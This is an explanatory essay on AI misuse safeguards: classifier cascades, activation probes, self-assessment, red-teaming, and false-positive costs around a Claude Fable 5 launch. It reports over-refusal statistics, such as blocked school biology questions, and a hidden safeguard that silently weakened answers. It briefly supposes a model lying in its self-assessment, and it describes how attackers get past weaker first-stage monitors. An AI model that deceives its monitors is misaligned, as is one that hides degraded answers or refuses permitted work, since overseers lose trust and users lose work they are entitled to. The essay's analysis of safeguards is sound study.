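If training leaves rare failures in a model, a developer can still try to catch them while people use it. A careful check may require another language model to read the whole conversation, which wastes computing power when someone has only asked for a pancake recipe. *Conditional computation* means using more computation on some inputs than on others. Developers already do this to save money, by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. For safety, the usual form is a cascade, in which a check that uses little computation screens every input and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

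### The cost and detection rate of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one query, c₂ the cost of running the second, and e the share of queries that the first stage escalates, or passes on. The average cost per query is

c₁ + e × c₂

Now let d₁ be the share of dangerous queries that the first stage escalates, and d₂ the share of those that the second stage flags. The cascade's detection rate is

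d₁ × d₂

If the first stage escalates 95% of dangerous queries and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%.

False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless queries and the second flags 1% of those, the cascade flags only 0.1% of harmless queries. The developer can therefore let the first stage escalate on slight suspicion, since a mistaken escalation uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone.

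Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first stage uses about a third as much compute as its second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the formula gives 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 per query. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77% of the total, which is the share they report.

Escalating fewer queries would save little computation in such a system. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cascade would use a third as much computation as running the second stage on every query. A developer who wants a much larger saving needs a first stage that uses much less computation.

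The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier it replaced, mainly because of a newer second-stage classifier and improvements to the software pipeline. Without any first stage, these changes would have cut computation threefold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures imply.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

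Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making certain restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

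That generation classified prompts and answers separately, and red-teamers found dangerous exchanges in which each half looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an *exchange classifier*. It evaluates the prompt first, then evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time as the model writes. If a later batch makes the exchange look dangerous, the system can stop the answer partway through. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than their own version of the previous generation, so they turned to cascades.

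Attacks that get past the older classifiers may also make the model much less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers found this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

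### How the probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score z. The function

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

turns the score into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already calculated the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

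Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same words and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag, and they gave more weight to the tokens with the highest averaged scores:

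loss = Σ wₜ × ℓₜ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, and ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s in the exchange. They set τ to 1, and a smaller value would concentrate the loss more on the highest scores.

If three points in an answer have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.05 under equal weights, so training hardly penalises the low early scores. When the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.03 instead of 1.05, so training strongly discourages a confident false alarm, which matters because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

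They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used to train it. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than against a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and fewer than against a classifier a third of that size. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging two classifiers, apparently because the probe's errors were less correlated with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure performance, which makes the results look slightly too good, but equal weights did almost as well.

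### The complete system

In the final version, the probe screens every exchange while the model is writing. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier examines the exchange too, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment (a trial in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it). The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a billion exchanges would produce about 55 million escalations and 500,000 refusals. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals as the complete system.

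The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, with cost measured against their version of the previous generation.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
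| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about as much compute as the cascade formula predicts. On the table's scale, running the updated Haiku classifier on everything would take about 50, and 5.5% of that is 2.75. The probe uses almost no compute, so the second stage now accounts for nearly all of the total, whereas the first stage accounted for most of it in the earlier cascade. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

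The final system refused about 40% more traffic than the two-stage cascade. The 87% drop in refusals reported in Anthropic's announcement is relative to the original classifiers, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about 32% relative to the previous generation as rebuilt for this study.

### What the red-teaming established

Red-teamers could earn up to $35,000 for breaking the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one such attack on the final system, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions at that level of detail.

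One vulnerability is too few to estimate the final system's rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the previous generation's rate of 0.019. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of a result this favourable to the new one. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour over the previous generation about one time in 20. That comparison is also rough, because attempts by the same person aren't independent and the later tests used partly different questions and rewards.

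Skilled people needed dozens of hours to find a serious weakness, which is more informative. But 1,736 hours is only about one person's working year. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, nobody found an attack that worked on all the questions either. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most queries in a domain, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

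### Having the model assess its own conversation

Probes add little computation because they reuse the main model's calculations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reuse them. After Claude responds, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The model has already stored its intermediate calculations for the conversation, so it doesn't have to process the text again.

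On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so a dangerous conversation that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation for answering users, while separate classifiers can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. The quality of the assessments depends heavily on the model. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%.

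Anthropic trained Claude to do this by having it imitate assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarding it for accurate ones. To test whether Claude could detect new kinds of misuse, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data. Detection in the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is encouraging for rare dangers, since developers can't collect examples of every kind in advance. But Claude would probably also miss any kind of harm that the stronger model doesn't recognise.

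Self-assessment was much less useful for blocking answers. As a live filter, it would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a block can keep changing the prompt until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team.

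Grouping conversations by account makes an imperfect detector much more useful. Suppose an account has ten dangerous conversations in a day, and each has a 78% chance of being flagged. The account is almost certain to get at least three flags, while a harmless account with 20 conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of getting three. These calculations assume that flags are independent. A toxicologist's conversations might all look suspicious for the same innocent reason, so a harmless account like that could easily get three flags.

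Since June, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other tools had missed. According to 凤凰网, one business customer's account had more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led to a gang using Claude to automate romance scams.

### Screening by topic or by stakes

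The first stage can screen for a topic rather than for danger itself. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier of the company's system for biology is a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is about biology. The second tier is a reasoning model that works out what kind of biological help an answer gives and whether to block it.

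A topic filter is harder to fool in one respect, because an attacker has to hide the subject of the question as well as the intent. A dangerous biology question disguised as homework may get past a classifier that looks for harmful intent, but a topic filter still sends it to the second tier because it is about biology. The filter also escalates every harmless biology question. The extra computation is manageable while biology is a small share of traffic, but a similar filter for computer code would send a large share of some services' queries to the second tier.

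*Detecting high-stakes interactions with activation probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) instead screened for signs that a conversation could lead to serious harm, so a person in crisis can set off the probe as easily as someone planning an attack. The probes were trained on artificial examples but also worked on real conversations. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They give one score for a whole text, whereas Anthropic's gives a running score that can be used to stop an answer partway.

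Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, a serious weakness because a user can paste in an entire book. Google's researchers designed probes that handled long texts better, but these still needed varied training data to be reliable on other unfamiliar inputs. Like Anthropic, the researchers got the best balance of accuracy and computation by combining a probe with a language model that examined only some cases.

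### Spending more on the answer

A developer can also spend the extra computation on the answer. In September 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen. Fable 5's fallback instead sends flagged requests to a less capable model. Both choices make sense, because a person in distress needs a better answer and someone asking about a weapon should get less help.

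If this routing sends 1% of conversations to a model that uses ten times as much computation, total computation rises by only 9%. The ordinary model still answers any conversation that the routing misses, so the outcome in those cases depends on how well that model handles distress.

Longer reasoning seems to make models harder to attack, though not always. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two early reasoning models while varying how much computation the models used for reasoning. In many cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against those attacks. Longer reasoning helped less when the rules left room for argument about whether a request was acceptable. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that some attacks designed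 for reasoning models used long reasoning to make refusals less likely.

More reasoning probably helps most when the model has learned the relevant rule and only has to detect that it applies. It is less likely to help when an attacker controls what the model reasons about. Longer reasoning therefore can't replace a separate check.

### Dangerous queries that look ordinary

The main weakness of all these designs is that the first stage may misclassify a dangerous query as ordinary, so the query never reaches the more compute-intensive check. Attackers therefore only have to get past the first stage, which is usually the weaker of the two because it has to use little compute.

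Developers also have trouble measuring how often this happens. For their two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. That is a sensible way to set it, but the resulting detection rate applies only to known attacks. The red-teamers could attack both stages, so their results cover this weakness, but only for the methods they tried.

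One remedy is to audit a random sample of the queries that the first stage lets through. If the final system sent 1% of them to the second stage, its second-stage computation would rise by about 17%. Each dangerous query that the first stage missed would have only a 1% chance of being checked, but if an attacker sent 300 such queries, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was checked.

Audits also let the developer estimate how many dangerous exchanges the first stage misses. Out of a billion exchanges, a 1% audit would cover about 9.45 million that the probe had not escalated. If the second stage found nothing dangerous among them, the developer could estimate by the rule of three that the first stage misses fewer than about 300 dangerous exchanges per billion. This estimate includes only exchanges that the second stage would recognise as dangerous. Random audits are therefore good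 at revealing a common blind spot but unlikely to stop a single grave query.

Another remedy is to add a second low-compute check that fails in different ways, and to escalate a query if either check flags it. Whether independent errors help depends on how the checks are combined. The table gives detection rates for two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous queries.

| Rule | Both miss the same queries | Misses are independent |
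|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both checks flag (cascade) | 90% | 81% |
| Flag if either check flags | 90% | 99% |

In a cascade, independent errors reduce detection, because each stage misses queries that the other would have caught. The probe and the classifier in Anthropic's final system make fairly independent errors, but the system benefits from this only on exchanges the probe escalates, because the classifier never examines the rest. Adding another check to the first stage would fix that but escalate more traffic, perhaps 11% instead of 5.5%. The 99% figure is also a best case, since an attacker can look for a query that gets past both.

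A more capable misuse check may be less independent of the model it checks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that spotting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful models can catch subtler cases. Self-assessment improves steeply with model size, which supports this. But O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that after a successful jailbreak, self-assessment relies on the model that was just fooled to judge the same conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already fooled it. O’Shei expects developers to keep both kinds of check, which seems right. If a model deliberately deceived its users, it could also lie in its self-assessment, so a separate check would be more important.

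Developers also need to test the layers separately, because one layer can hide another's failure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of OpenAI's model before its release in November. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused every time, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

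### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Later review can use more computation than a live check, because no user is waiting for an answer. It can also reveal a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues have a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns across requests. They call this early research with room to improve.

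However, review happens after the answer has been sent. It can still stop a scam that needs thousands of messages, but when one answer is enough to cause grave harm, review can only help identify the person who received it. The live check therefore has to catch such queries before they are answered.

Review also depends on records, and a single mistake can disable both blocking and logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended for internal use, that prevented the classifiers from blocking contractors' conversations and the system from logging what the classifiers flagged. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that software bugs can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are.

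Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

They could do this only because the raw transcripts still existed. Some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep their conversations, which rules out this kind of search. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun a public trial of a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

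## What false alarms cost, and who bears them

Even careful screening will flag some harmless queries. Because dangerous queries are so rare, a very accurate classifier can still produce hundreds of false positives for every correct flag.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one query in a million is dangerous, and a classifier flags 99% of dangerous queries and 0.05% of harmless ones. A billion queries will include 1,000 dangerous ones, and the classifier will flag 990 of them. It will also flag about 500,000 harmless queries, so only about one flagged query in 500 is dangerous.

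The share of flags that are right is called *precision*. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table shows how precision responds when one of these numbers changes.

| Per billion queries | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 990 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
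| False positive rate of 0.005% | 990 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| False positive rate of 0.0001% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| One query in 10,000 is dangerous | 99,000 | 500,000 | 17% |

Catching more of the dangerous queries barely raises the share of flags that are right, because nearly all traffic is harmless and false positives far outnumber correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall 500-fold, to one in a million.

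A flag still raises the chance that a query is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 500. A harmless query has only a one in 2,000 chance of being flagged. A company can therefore truthfully say that its filter almost never stops a harmless query, even though nearly every query it stops is harmless.

### Precision in real traffic

Developers rarely publish the precision of their safeguards. In November, OpenAI (2026) released a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. That would raise precision by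 a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

Early users of the classifier reported very different results. Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different outcomes, and abuse images may also be more common on one service than the other. That difference alone can greatly change the share of flags that are correct. If a classifier caught 90% of abuse images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other images, 99.9% of its flags would be correct on a test set in which half the images are abusive, but only 8% would be correct on a service where one image in 10,000 is.

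Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85% to 90% for other racial groups, so it missed them two and a half to four times as often. They warn that if the test images reflect real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity, since nobody can tell whether other companies' unpublished classifiers do better.

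### When a block is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't prove that a filter is too strict, because one miss may do far more harm than one wrongful block. Let p be the chance that a query is dangerous, given everything the classifier has detected. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless query and L the loss from answering a dangerous one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and answering has an expected cost of pL, so blocking is better when

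pL > (1 − p)c

which rearranges to

p > c/(c + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block queries with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000, and the developer should block a query even when it is 99.998% certain to be harmless. In the base-rate example, where one flagged query in 500 is dangerous, blocking them all is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 505 times as bad as a wrongful block.

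At a ratio of one million, the threshold falls just below the base rate of one in a million, so the developer should block even an average query and answer only queries that look safer.

This makes the estimate of L very important. L is the average harm that a dangerous answer adds, so it is close to zero if an attacker could easily get the same answer elsewhere.

Falling back to a less capable model lowers c. Suppose a refusal costs the user 1 unit, a somewhat worse answer costs 0.1, and L is 100,000. Fallback then lowers the threshold from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The weaker model may give an attacker some help. If it gives a fifth as much as the stronger model would, a correct flag prevents a loss of only 80,000, and the threshold is 1 in 800,000. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify flagging many more harmless queries, but if false positives increase more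 than tenfold, they will cost users more in total than they did with refusals.

The formula adds up harms regardless of who bears them. Users bear most of c, and victims of misuse bear most of L. The developer bears a share of each through lost customers and a damaged reputation. It may therefore set the filter too loosely, because it doesn't suffer the full harm of a miss, or too strictly, because it would get the blame for a catastrophe but little blame for thousands of small annoyances.

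### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

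Those safeguards had an unusually wide *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless queries that Anthropic deliberately blocked so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cybersecurity margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and the classifiers allowed only requests that looked very clearly safe. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users, but accepted that so they could use the model's other abilities.

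Anthropic initially blocked almost everything in biology. Its older classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

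Intent is particularly hard to infer in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a weapons project as this kind of research. Anthropic could have held back the whole model until it had a more precise classifier, but it says this would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

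The safeguards held up well against attack, though not perfectly. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing.

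### Who the filters stopped

Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions involved fallback. This could mean that everyone was interrupted occasionally or that a few people were interrupted constantly. If 4% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Outside measurements suggest that the burden of false alarms was concentrated. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8, given the same questions, answered them all.

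| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The sample is small, so the gap between school biology and virology could easily be chance. The overall figure of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, so it isn't the rate users encountered. But if the filter had blocked less than 82% of school biology questions like these, it would have had under a 5% chance of blocking all 15.

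Other testers ran into the same problem. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. The exam questions on computer security got through, perhaps because they asked about concepts rather than requiring work on code. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards.

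Fallback also didn't help everyone. According to the newsletter Natural 20, developers who connected their own software to the model got a blocked response unless they built the fallback themselves. The blocked exam questions also produced errors in Claude Code, where one error can halt a long automated job. For these users, c was closer to its value for a refusal, or sometimes much higher.

An unnoticed change of model can also make scientists' experiments hard to repeat. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide to biology access under a later version, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback to another model.

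### The hidden safeguard

The biggest complaints were about false positives that users couldn't see. Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models, which used methods such as altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card but not in the launch announcement. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300,000 requests in every billion, and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

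Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Secrecy also had practical advantages. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) explains that a slightly worse answer gives automated jailbreaking methods much less information than a visible block does. Anthropic later added that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and fewer false positives.

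The critics mainly argued that a false positive does more harm when it is hidden. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits users' complaints with improving earlier classifiers, and users can't complain about a block they don't know about. Safety researchers, whose work often resembles the development of frontier models, couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was giving them its best answers. If 0.03% of requests are affected but nobody knows which, everyone in the field has to wonder whether the safeguards caused each poor answer. The open-model builder who writes Interconnects said he could not trust the best model in the world for his own work.

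Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions. The change ended the secrecy but did not resolve the disagreement about whether a company should restrict work that could help its competitors.

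### The jailbreak report and the suspension

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

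Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only unlocked requests within the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous, and had given access to routine defensive work.

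The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns. A new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

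If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the suspension was itself a very harmful false alarm. It cut off ordinary users and the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to secure critical software. A wide safety margin may make such alarms more likely. The more harmless requests a classifier is meant to block, the more ways there are to bypass it without reaching anything dangerous, and outsiders may struggle to tell these bypasses from serious ones.

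### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft after Fable 5 returned that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
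| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for instance, there is no quick fix or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

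Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step were a factor of five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. It makes sense to add scores on this scale because they are logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the original quantities. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful to an attacker and available to ten times as many attackers could plausibly do 100 times as much harm.

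Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find it just before that would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0 or close to it, since other models could do the same tasks.

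The scale could help a government decide when an urgent response is justified, but it leaves much to judgement. A developer would benefit from finding that its competitors' models can do whatever its own jailbroken model did, so outside experts would need to check the comparison. The levels also indicate L only roughly, because "several times more serious" could mean three times or ten.

### How Anthropic narrowed the margin

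On 7 August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, and the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly got through, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Flagged requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

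Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still fell back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore removed most of the false positives, but left many of those that probably did the most harm.

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, which lets more dangerous queries through, or by making the classifier better at telling dangerous queries from harmless ones. Anthropic says that its new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad purposes. It did not publish the old and new miss rates with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

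A wider margin doesn't always mean more false positives. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, because the model was more capable, but its safeguards gave fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Any user could also have the new model look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still triggered fallbacks more often than Opus 5, which has weaker cyber capabilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. The difference in fallback rates fits the threshold formula, since a missed dangerous query does less harm when the model is less capable.

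Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and kept strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. For professionals who need more access, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) points to two expanded verification programmes, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

### Verified access

Some legitimate work looks like an attack. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and practise moving from one machine to another. Anthropic puts these activities in a "high-risk dual use" category and blocks them on Fable 5. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it, which a classifier usually can't determine from the request. Verified access supplies that information by checking the user.

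Vetting users lowers the base rate. Suppose it makes a dangerous query 100 times rarer, at one in 100 million. With the classifier from the base-rate example, a flagged query from a vetted user has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being dangerous. If L is 100,000 and c is 1, that is still above the threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the developer should block it. But a wrongful block probably harms a professional more than a curious member of the public. If c is 10, the threshold rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the developer should answer.

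Verification can justify looser safeguards for professionals only if it excludes dangerous people. Attackers have a strong reason to steal a vetted account or get a job at a vetted organisation, because they would face fewer safeguards there and perhaps a more trusting safety team.

Verification also shifts the burden of false alarms onto people who can't get verified. Anthropic began its biology programme with a small number of researchers, and IntuitionLabs described it in September as invitation-only. Students, independent researchers and small firms will probably find it hardest to qualify, and the public model may block them more often as a result of the programme. If that model receives 1,000 legitimate virology queries for every dangerous one, and 900 of the legitimate ones move to the verified programme, the dangerous share rises from 0.1% to 1%. That strengthens the case for blocking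 the remaining 100 legitimate queries.

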